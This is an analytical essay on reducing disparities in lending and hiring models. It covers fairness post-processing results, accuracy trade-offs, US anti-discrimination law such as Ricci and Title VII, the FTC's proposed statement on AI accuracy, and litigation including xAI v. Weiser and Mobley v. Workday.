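Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular tool called ThresholdOptimizer, which sets separate thresholds for each group after training. The eight evaluations used seven independent data sources. The tool was supposed to equalize the rate at which models predicted the outcome in each group, with these results among others:

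| Data and type of model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Passing the bar exam, gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
| School mathematics, gradient boosting | 23.7 points | 21.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Farm business loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | Not measured |

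The bar exam results show how much the loss of accuracy can vary between two models trained on the same data. Part of that loss comes from a change in thresholds rather than from making the models fairer. The original models used a standard threshold, while the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who have the outcome and people who don't. Narla did not test the effect of that change on its own.

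The tool reduced the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and data that started with a gap above 20 points. It increased the gap in three of the four that started below 5 points. Two of those three used the farm loan data, where the groups were types of business rather than people with a protected trait, so the evidence that the tool harms nearly equal models is weak. The increases are still a good reason to measure the gap before trying to reduce it.

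Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and changing the decision for that one person could move a group's rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 combinations improved. The remaining failure was a random forest that had almost memorised its training data. The tool had chosen thresholds on the same data, so they worked badly for new people. Choosing thresholds on separate data cut the gap from 23.5 points to 0.7.

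The consumer loan results are more troubling. Before the repair, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the repaired model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% defaulted. A lender that used those predictions would refuse many more poor borrowers than before, even though the ratio had improved.

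Evidence from hiring is scarcer. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. Models trained on the adjusted data seemed to reach parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured them with data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat similar applicants from different groups. For language models that screen applicants, tests such as AgentFairBench use invented profiles. Because these applicants never do the job, the tests can reveal a disparity but not how much accuracy would be lost by removing it.

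### Accuracy at predicting what?

A loss of accuracy matters only if the label is worth predicting. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that much of the accuracy supposedly lost to fairness constraints reflects biased labels. They trained models on the COMPAS data, counting a COMPAS score of 6 or more as high risk, then required equal rates of high-risk predictions. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else.

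They do not consider this a real loss, because COMPAS predicts arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime at the same rate. In data they cite, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests and an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. A model that predicts fewer arrests of Black defendants could predict crimes more accurately while predicting arrests less accurately.

That is plausible for drug offences, but the article doesn't establish it for its own model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also compared the predictions with records of who reoffended within two years. The article labels the two kinds of error inconsistently, but its explanation implies that mistaken high-risk ratings fell from 90 to 3 while mistaken low-risk ratings rose from 231 to 421, which increased total errors by about a third. The reoffending records also depend on arrests, so they cannot settle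 the argument either way.

Some ways of reducing disparities would preserve accuracy only if the label were badly wrong. According to our lender's records, 20% of B's low scorers would repay. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, approving them would be right only if the true figure were above 50%, so the records would have to be wrong about more than 30 in every 100 of these people. For applicants just below the threshold, a much smaller error would be enough.

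The article also summarises a 2023 study of US mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, in which the label was whether a lender had approved the application. A fairness constraint reduced the approval gap between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. Overall accuracy, measured as agreement with past lenders' decisions, fell by about 3 points. If those lenders turned away good Black applicants, a fair model's decisions should differ from theirs. The study doesn't show how many of the newly approved borrowers would have repaid, which matters most to a lender.

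### Gains that vanish, move or fall on a few people

Searching through many models can make the chosen one look fairer than it is. Suppose a developer tests 60 models, each on a different random sample of 1,000 people per group, and all of them have a true gap of 20 points. Chance alone would move each measured gap by about 2.2 points in a typical test, and the smallest of the 60 measured gaps would be about 15 points. This apparent improvement of about 5 points is as large as the rival model's, but none of it would appear in use. The effect is usually smaller if the models share a test sample. Hays and colleagues account for it in their analysis, and the simplest protection is to test the chosen model again on data not used to choose it.

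Choosing the best model for each group is harder when a group is small. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues also tried this approach with racial groups. It worked less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population, probably because a model can look best in a small group by luck. When they resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, the approach became competitive.

A repair for one group can also harm another. Suppose half the applicants in each of our lender's groups are women, and the original model approves men and women equally. A new model with the same approval totals as the rival might produce this:

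| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A, men and women approved | 300 and 300 | 290 and 290 |
| B, men and women approved | 200 and 200 | 260 and 170 |
| Gap between A and B | 20 points | 15 points |
| Gap between men and women | 0 | 9 points |

The racial gap shrinks, but a gap opens between men and women, and women in group B do worse than before. A developer who measured race alone would see only the improvement.

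A small average loss in accuracy can hide a much larger loss for one group. In the mortgage study, accuracy fell by 3 points overall, but by 15 points for Black applicants and 2 points for others. When our lender equalized its error rates, the whole loss fell on the 138 people whose decisions it reversed at random. Of the 69 people it newly refused in A, about 55 would have repaid. Of the 69 it newly approved in B, about 55 would default, which could leave them with debts and a damaged credit record.

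Even a switch between equally accurate models changes who gets a loan. This is not a strong objection to switching, since the people who benefited from the old model's mistakes were no more entitled to that benefit than anyone else. But a company that says the switch has no drawbacks should mean that it has none on average, because some applicants will be refused loans they would have received under the old model.

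### When is a cut free, cheap or costly?

Disparities can be cut without losing accuracy or calibration when the current model falls short of the best achievable trade-off between them. Common reasons are a poorly chosen label, a feature that adds to the disparity without improving predictions, or a developer who trained one model without looking for alternatives. The clearest example so far is the hospital score that predicted medical costs instead of illness. Correcting the label made the score both fairer and better at predicting illness.

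Once a model is on the frontier, the accuracy lost by narrowing the gap in approval rates depends mostly on how many people are near the threshold and how large a reduction the company wants. With many borderline applicants, closing a few points of the gap loses almost no accuracy. The loss is greater when the gap is large or the model separates people sharply. In our lending example, a perfect predictor would have a 12-point gap, and removing it would lower accuracy by 6 points, or half a point for each point of the gap. The lender's cruder score loses only 0.3 points of accuracy for each point. Better prediction therefore doesn't reduce the accuracy lost by equalizing approval rates, although it does reduce the number of people the lender misjudges.

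In practice, lenders have to decide how much accuracy they will give up. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that companies search for alternative models in very different ways. Some develop thousands of candidates and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes a similar tolerance of one to two percentage points. It also reports that some institutions accept a model whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the current one, and that others accept any model that beats an earlier version of their own system.

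With its two scores, our lender could cut its gap by 3 to 7 points if it were allowed a tolerance of one or two points. If its scores were evenly spread and it could lawfully set a different threshold for each group, a one-point tolerance would be enough to close the 20-point gap.

The margin of error is a stranger standard because it would require companies with less data to accept less accurate alternatives. The lender's 80% accuracy has a margin of about 1.8 points either way when tested on 2,000 applicants, but 5.5 points when tested on 200. Comparing both models on the same applicants would measure the difference in their accuracy more precisely, because most of the chance variation affects them equally.

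The choice of tolerance can decide a real dispute. Black et al. (2024) describe how Upstart, an online lender, agreed to let an outside monitor examine its model for discrimination. The monitor found an alternative model with smaller disparities, but Upstart and the monitor could not agree whether its slightly lower measured accuracy ruled it out.

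## Can reducing a disparity break other laws?

Many of the easiest ways to reduce a disparity treat people differently according to their group, as the race-specific thresholds in Johnson County and the lender's swap of 69 applicants did. A company that does this to avoid a disparate-impact claim may give the people who lose out a disparate-treatment claim. That claim is often easier to prove because the group variable is in the code, and business necessity is not a defence to it under Title VII.

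In general, a repair carries less legal risk the further it keeps group membership from the decision about any one person.

### Separate cut-offs and adjusted scores

Since 1991, Title VII (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)) has barred employers from treating test scores differently by group when they hire or promote. They may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of a candidate's sex, race, color, national origin or religion.

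Congress was reacting to a practice called race-norming. In the 1980s the US Employment Service encouraged state job agencies to report an applicant's aptitude score as a percentile among people of the same racial group. Employers saw the same score for two applicants at the 70th percentile of different groups, even if one had a much lower raw score. The percentile repair described earlier does the same thing.

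In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that score adjustments continue, reasoning that the test's errors screened out capable Black and Hispanic workers more often than capable white ones. This is the argument for equal opportunity. Two years later, Congress outlawed these adjustments, which were the most direct way to achieve it.

The ban has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. In the earlier example of differential prediction, an employer who used the men's regression line for everyone underrated women's performance by 6 points. Adding 12 points to every woman's test score would correct the error, but the statute forbids it. The employer would have to change the test instead. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), where an employer charged women more than men for the same monthly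 pension because women live longer on average. The Court found that this discriminated against individual women, even though the average was correct.

The ban does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that federal age discrimination law lets an employer favour older workers over younger ones, so a lower cut-off for applicants in their sixties is legally much safer than one for women. Some state laws, however, also protect younger people.

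Courts have allowed some sex-specific standards in fitness tests. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer did 29 and sued, relying partly on the score ban. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physical differences and demand equal effort from men and women. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a score computed from résumés. Whether such a score is an "employment related test" is unsettled, but Title VII's general rule against disparate treatment covers separate cut-offs either way.

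In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court gave employers a possible way around that general rule by allowing voluntary affirmative action plans that addressed a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. It has not overruled those cases, but a developer who relied on them today would take a large legal risk.

Credit and housing law have no equivalent of the 1991 ban, but they still prohibit separate cut-offs by race or sex, because a lender that uses them is treating applicants differently on a forbidden ground. The main exception for credit was the special purpose program, but under the CFPB's new rule, for-profit lenders can no longer base one on race or sex. Regulation B does let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

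A government that classifies people by race must also satisfy strict scrutiny under the Constitution, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Johnson County's race-specific thresholds would face that test if the county used them to decide whom to help. San Jose's thresholds for richer and poorer neighbourhoods would not face it, because income is not a suspect classification.

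### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The leading case on repairing a disparity after the fact began in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 the city gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Firefighters had studied for months, and Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape. These were the results, in the order white, Black and Hispanic:

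| | Took the exam | Passed | Pass rates | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 43, 19, 15 | 25, 6, 3 | 58%, 32%, 20% | 10 white |
| Captain | 25, 8, 8 | 16, 3, 3 | 64%, 38%, 38% | 7 white, 2 Hispanic |

The impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.54 and 0.59. There were too few candidates for either gap between Black and white pass rates to be significant at the 5% level (z = 1.9 and 1.3), but the ratios were low enough to worry the city's lawyers. After several hearings, the civil service board split 2–2 on whether to certify the results, so the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

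The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009, five to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the successful candidates, which was disparate treatment. An employer could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates established only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

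The majority found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative existed. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers and observed them at work. One proposed alternative was to reduce the weight of the written part from 60% to 30%, but nobody had shown that the new formula would be as valid. Kennedy added that reweighting after the fact might violate the ban on altering scores. A deployer who sees an unwelcome shortlist and adjusts the model's weights until it improves might face the same problem.

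Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought an employer with good cause to doubt its test should be free to abandon it. The majority's standard puts employers in an awkward position, because the evidence that entitles an employer to discard a test is largely the evidence a plaintiff would use against the employer. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter with the top score on the oral part of the lieutenant exam, soon sued New Haven too, over the weight of the written part. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that *Ricci* did not bar his suit.

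Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the ruling had only postponed a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". He argued that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions push employers to make decisions because of racial outcomes. He reasoned that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, it should also forbid the government to make employers do so. He suggested that the conflict could be avoided by treating a disparity only as evidence that helps expose deliberate discrimination.

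Kennedy also wrote for the majority that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers a fair opportunity to people of every race. A developer who compares candidate models before deployment is therefore in a much better position than a deployer who discards rankings the model has already produced.

### Using the trait only in training

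A developer can use group membership during training and withhold it from the finished model. The penalty on disparity described earlier works this way. The developer needs to know the groups to calculate the penalty, but the deployed model never receives an applicant's race or sex, so two applicants with otherwise identical data get the same score.

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, found that a model that isn't given group membership may reduce a disparity by rewarding features that correlate with it. In their simulated hiring problem, the model learned to favour long hair, which was irrelevant to the work. This helped men with long hair and hurt women with short hair.

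The lender could run into the same problem. Suppose that 90 of A's high scorers and 20 of B's live in one district, while 20 of A's low scorers and 90 of B's live in another. Once we know the score, the district tells us nothing more about repayment. A model trained with a penalty might refuse everyone in the first set and approve everyone in the second. Compare that with reversing 70 decisions in each group directly:

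| | Reverse decisions by group | Reverse decisions by district |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 530 and 470 | 530 and 470 |
| Decisions reversed | 140 | 220 |
| High scorers refused in B | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 73.4% |

The district version reaches the same approval rates with 80 more reversals, and it turns away 20 good prospects in the group it was supposed to help. It is worse for nearly everyone, but the lender could say it never looked at an applicant's group.

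Courts have not settled whether that is enough. The lender's best argument is that no refused applicant could show that a different race would have changed the result. The counterargument is that disparate treatment includes choosing a neutral rule *because of* its effect on a group, and the penalty exists to produce such an effect. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) concludes that building race into the training objective probably is disparate treatment, and looks to affirmative action law to justify it. That justification has since become harder to rely on.

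The CFPB's ban on intentional proxies creates a more specific risk in credit. A lender that chose the two districts in order to approve more of group B would probably violate the ban. A lender has a better defence if its training procedure selected the districts automatically, but that defence is weaker if the lender inspected the model and knew what effect the districts had.

### Choosing among models that never see the trait

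The way to reduce a disparity with the least legal risk is to train several models without the protected trait as an input, measure the disparity each one produces, and deploy one that performs well and has a smaller disparity. Many lenders already do this. They use group membership only to compare the models, and the deployed model applies the same rule to every applicant.

*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) is a close precedent. A New York county gave police applicants a 25-part exam and then scored only nine parts, which it chose partly to reduce the disparity between Black and white applicants. The Second Circuit held that the county had neither treated anyone differently by race nor violated the ban on altering scores, because it scored everyone's nine parts the same way. The county chose the parts after people had taken the exam, which looks riskier since *Ricci*. A developer can avoid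 this problem by comparing models on past data.

Pauline Kim has made the fullest case that this kind of design is lawful. Joshua Kroll and colleagues had warned that *Ricci* might prevent a company from correcting a model after an audit. Kim's reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), reads the case more narrowly, because New Haven took away results that particular people had already earned, while a company that changes its model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) adds that building a model involves dozens of choices about labels, data and features, and that no applicant has a right to the version that favours them. Kim accepts that some repairs, such as racial quotas, would be disparate treatment, but argues that paying attention to race while removing unfair features is not.

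Model multiplicity strengthens this argument. If two models are equally accurate and differ because of random numbers used in training, people whom the first would have approved but not the second can hardly claim that they earned approval. The argument weakens when the less discriminatory model performs noticeably worse, because the developer is then giving up performance to reduce the disparity.

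The Justice Department takes a much broader view of disparate treatment. Its June 2026 opinion on Title VII holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter "racial balance", according to a passage quoted in a supportive blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*. In that case, a selective public school in Virginia had replaced its admissions test with criteria that didn't mention race, partly to make its intake more diverse, and the share of offers to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%. The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy, and its decision stands.

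Under the last step of a Title VII claim, an employer is liable for refusing an alternative with a smaller disparity. If the Justice Department is right, the employer would also be liable for adopting that alternative because of its smaller disparity. The department treats this conflict as a reason to narrow disparate-impact law. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that a neutral redesign is discrimination, since Congress wrote both rules into the same statute.

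A repair is even safer when it has a business reason apart from reducing the disparity. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues could switch from predicting costs to predicting illness because its program was for sick people, a reason that would apply even if every patient were of the same race.

### How far could the equal-protection argument reach?

The Equal Protection Clause restrains governments, so a private lender can't violate it by choosing a model. Critics instead use the clause to challenge laws that make companies act on disparities. Watson (2026) applies this argument to California's employment law in *The Coming Collision*, a working paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group. Watson argues that an employer that discovers a disparity must abandon the practice, change it or find an alternative, and that each response requires attention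 to race. Watson concludes that the law effectively compels racial decisions and must therefore survive strict scrutiny, at least when it applies to public employers.

However, the employer can also justify the practice and change nothing. Watson answers that the employer must still monitor racial outcomes and respond to them. But an employer that counts its applicants by race, finds its test valid and keeps it has not treated anyone differently. The argument is stronger when an employer isn't sure its evidence would persuade a court, because quietly evening out the numbers may be cheaper than a trial.

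Three recent Supreme Court decisions have raised the stakes:

- *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It did not interpret Title VII, but it made it much harder to argue that diversity or a general wish to correct disparities can justify a racial classification.
- *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned a heterosexual woman who said she had lost out at work to gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence of discrimination, and the Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The decision didn't change what counts as discrimination. It means that a man or a white applicant who loses out because of a fairness repair can sue on the same terms as anybody else.
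- *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is the closest parallel to a repaired model. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after judges found that its previous map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Court struck down the new map as a racial gerrymander, so the attempt to comply with one civil rights law did not excuse the use of race.

The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the Justice Department wants to "update" *Griggs* by borrowing *Callais*'s requirement of a strong inference of intent, and that the department also relies on a Supreme Court order of June 2, 2026 in *Allen v. Milligan*, which refers to "our color-blind Constitution". If the Court agreed, employers would face less legal risk from a disparity and more from trying to reduce it. The Court has not yet ruled on whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional, and until it does,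 lower courts have to apply both those provisions and *Ricci*.

### Do fairness repairs make a model untruthful?

The Trump administration also objects that fairness requirements make models give false answers. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to explain how federal law could override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced.

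The FTC issued its proposal on July 1, 2026, by a 2–0 vote (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026). The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC reasons that because companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, users reasonably expect the most accurate output the technology allows. A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal therefore deceives those users, even if it does so to obey a state law. Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception. The FTC suggests that Section 5 may override state laws that require such steering.

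A company could avoid the problem by telling people what its model is designed to do. The law firm Steptoe sees this as a way to comply with both federal and state law, provided the notice is clear, prominent and persistent. A line in the terms of service would probably not be sufficient. Arnold & Porter observes that the FTC may expect notices to reach the people a system is used on as well as the company that bought it. The proposal gives little detail about wording, so it is unclear whether "this model complies with anti-discrimination law" would be enough.

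Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. Their joint comment, filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), argues that a model has no neutral original output to distort, because developers always shape its output through their choice of data and training methods. It also argues that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law, so an agency can't do so through a policy statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, adds in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law. It argues that algorithmic discrimination may itself be an unfair practice under Section 5, because it causes serious harm that people can't avoid and that no benefit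 outweighs.

Both sides overstate their case about accuracy. The lender's swap lowers accuracy by about 4 points, although the attorneys general contend that adjustments to prevent discrimination don't reduce it. The FTC's theory doesn't distinguish repairs that mislead people from repairs that don't. Adding points to one group's scores misleads anyone who reads them as probabilities. Changing only the thresholds misleads nobody, nor does choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, and correcting a bad label makes the output more truthful.

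The deception theory also fits chatbots better than lending models. A lender that orders a repair knows about it and isn't deceived. But a vendor could face a serious deception claim if it sells a "most accurate" score with an undisclosed adjustment, as could a non-bank lender that tells applicants its decisions depend only on their finances. Section 5 does not give the FTC authority over banks.

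The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, according to the Federal Register. No final version had appeared by August 2026, so a company that plans around the statement should check whether the FTC has adopted one since. Even a final statement would announce how the agency intends to enforce the law but would not bind the courts.

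### *xAI v. Weiser*

The lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act could have tested the constitutional argument on an AI law. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the original Act. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI claimed the law violated free speech, was too vague and burdened commerce between states. xAI also challenged an exemption in the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which allowed the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

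The Justice Department (2026) intervened on April 24 in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI bias law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department relies only on equal protection and objects that the Act both compelled and authorised discrimination. It argues that the Act compelled discrimination because deployers would adjust their models until the disparities disappeared. In zero-sum settings such as hiring, the department argues, making a model more favourable to one group makes it less favourable to another (quoted in PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*).

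That is true of hiring for a fixed number of jobs, but the same objection would rule out any change of criteria, even one made purely for accuracy, because any such change moves places from some people to others. Lending isn't always zero-sum, since a lender with enough money can approve more people in B without approving fewer in A. The second objection is harder for Colorado to answer, because expressly permitting discrimination for the sake of diversity is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in *Students for Fair Admissions*.

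No judge has ruled on either objection. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an arrangement both sides had accepted. Colorado may not enforce the Act or any replacement passed in the same session, or open an investigation, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request as of November 16.

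Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its switch to disclosure removes most of what the Justice Department objected to. In *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), McDermott still expects xAI and the department to challenge the law, but the free-speech claims may now matter more than the equal protection claims.

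### The repaired lender rule

The lender's swap would be very hard to defend if A and B are racial groups or men and women. The lender refuses 69 high scorers in A while approving every high scorer in B, so each of the 69 could show that they would have received the loan as a member of B. The random draw doesn't help the lender, because it held the draw only for A's high scorers. The 69 could sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under the Fair Housing Act if the loans are mortgages, and under a Reconstruction-era statute on contracts if the groups are racial.

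The lender might reply that it was trying to avoid a disparate-impact claim. Even if a court applied *Ricci* to credit, the lender would need strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Its own records suggest it would have won, since the score predicts repayment equally well in both groups. If the rival model is available, the lender may have that evidence, but it could then adopt that model and would have no reason to discriminate.

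A lender may not be able to carry out the swap. Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so a car lender would have to guess each applicant's group from their name and address, then deny people loans based on that guess.

| Rule | Approved in A and B | Accuracy | Could changing only the applicant's group change the result? | Main legal risk, for race or sex |
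|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 and 400 | 80% | No | Disparate impact, where the law recognises it |
| Swap 69 in each group | 531 and 469 | 75.9% | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| Reverse decisions by district | 530 and 470 | 73.4% | No | Unsettled; intentional use of a proxy |
| Rival model | 580 and 430 | 79.7% | No | Low, unless courts adopt the Justice Department's view |

On these figures, the rival is the obvious choice, although it still leaves a 15-point gap. To narrow it further without using group membership, the lender would need information that identifies more of B's good borrowers.

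## Can the same model pass wherever it is used?

The rival model leaves a 15-point gap among one lender's applicants. If a vendor sold the same model to lenders in other cities, some would find a larger gap, some a smaller one and some none. A disparity depends on the model, who applies, where the deployer sets the threshold and what people do with the score.

### One score, many results

Suppose a second lender buys the original two-score model, and 500 of its 1,000 applicants in each group score high. It approves half of each group, so its impact ratio is 1.0, compared with 0.67 at the first lender. At both lenders, 80% of high scorers repay.

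Thresholds matter as much as applicants. Imagine a hiring score that follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, and an average in B that is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Three employers with identical applicants use different cutoffs:

| Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |

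The employer that screens out only the weakest applicants passes the four-fifths rule easily, while the one that interviews the top tenth fails it.

Calibration carries over to new places better, but only if people with the same data behave the same way there. Suppose a recession cuts group A's repayment rate from 56% to 30%. The model still gives a high score to 86% of future repayers and 27% of future defaulters. Among 1,000 applicants, about 257 repayers and 191 defaulters then score high, so a score of 0.8 now means a 57% chance of repayment. A lender that needs 75% to break even would lose money on these loans. If the recession did not affect group B, the same score would mean a 57% chance in group A and 80% in group B, so calibration within groups would fail too.

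Hiring vendors face a similar problem when they sell one tool for many jobs. Warden AI, which audits such tools, warns in CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) that a system that treats groups fairly on millions of retail CVs may behave differently on those of senior engineers or clinicians. Warden has a commercial interest in this warning, but it is consistent with *Albemarle*, where tests predicted performance in some jobs and not in others.

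### The pooling problem

A vendor with many customers can also combine their results, which may create a disparity that no customer has. Here, each employer selects the same share of both groups:

| | A applied | A selected | B applied | B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Employer 2 | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 1.0 |
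| Together | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 0.43 |

The pooled ratio is low because most of B's applicants chose the employer that rejects nearly everyone. Pooling can also hide a disparity that every customer has:

| | A applied | A selected | B applied | B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 600 | 42 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Employer 2 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 400 | 140 (35%) | 0.70 |
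| Together | 1,000 | 180 (18.0%) | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 0.99 |

Which figure should a claim against the vendor use? The plaintiff has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity. If the practice is the vendor's model, the natural comparison is between people who applied to the same employer, ideally for the same job. A statistician can then add up the results across employers:

shortfall in B = Σ (B's applicants × employer's overall selection rate − B's applicants selected)

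When each employer selects the same share of both groups, the shortfall is zero. In the other case, Employer 1 selects 8.7% of all its applicants. At that rate it would select 52 people from B, but it selects 42. Employer 2 selects 40% of its applicants, so it would select 160 people from B, but it selects 140. The total shortfall is about 30 people, although the pooled rates look equal.

An exception arises when the vendor's software also influences which employers consider an applicant, for instance by recommending jobs. The software may then have helped send B's applicants to Employer 1. If so, the pooled figure would include part of the software's effect that a comparison within employers would leave out.

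### *Mobley v. Workday*

The case most likely to test these questions is against Workday, which sells recruiting software to a large share of big US employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. Some rejections came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

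Mobley's lawyers first had to explain why a discrimination law for employers covers a software company. They argued that Workday was an employment agency or, if not, an agent of its customers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory in 2024 because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. She accepted the agent theory because employers had plausibly delegated to the software their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

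The agent theory does not cover every software vendor. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Neither would Workday if it only applied criteria that the employer alone had chosen. A vendor's risk of liability under this theory therefore increases as employers leave more of the decision to its model.

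On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday had objected that each employer decides whether to turn on its AI features and that the features' effects could differ between employers. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so members did not need to show that they would have got the job.

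This was a preliminary decision with a low standard of proof, and its main effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Lin addressed variation between employers by reasoning that a policy's "net disparate impact" can support a case even if some units show no disparity. She cited a case in which Costco wanted the court to examine promotions region by region. The comparison is imperfect because Costco was one company with top-down promotion practices, whereas Workday's customers are separate companies that select very different shares of their applicants. Lin did not specify in the order whether "net" means the pooled ratio or the sum of the differences within employers, and the answer would decide the case in the first pooling example.

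Several rulings followed in 2026:

- On March 6, Lin held that job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the opposite. An applicant who sued over the same software in Chicago or Atlanta would therefore probably lose the age claim.
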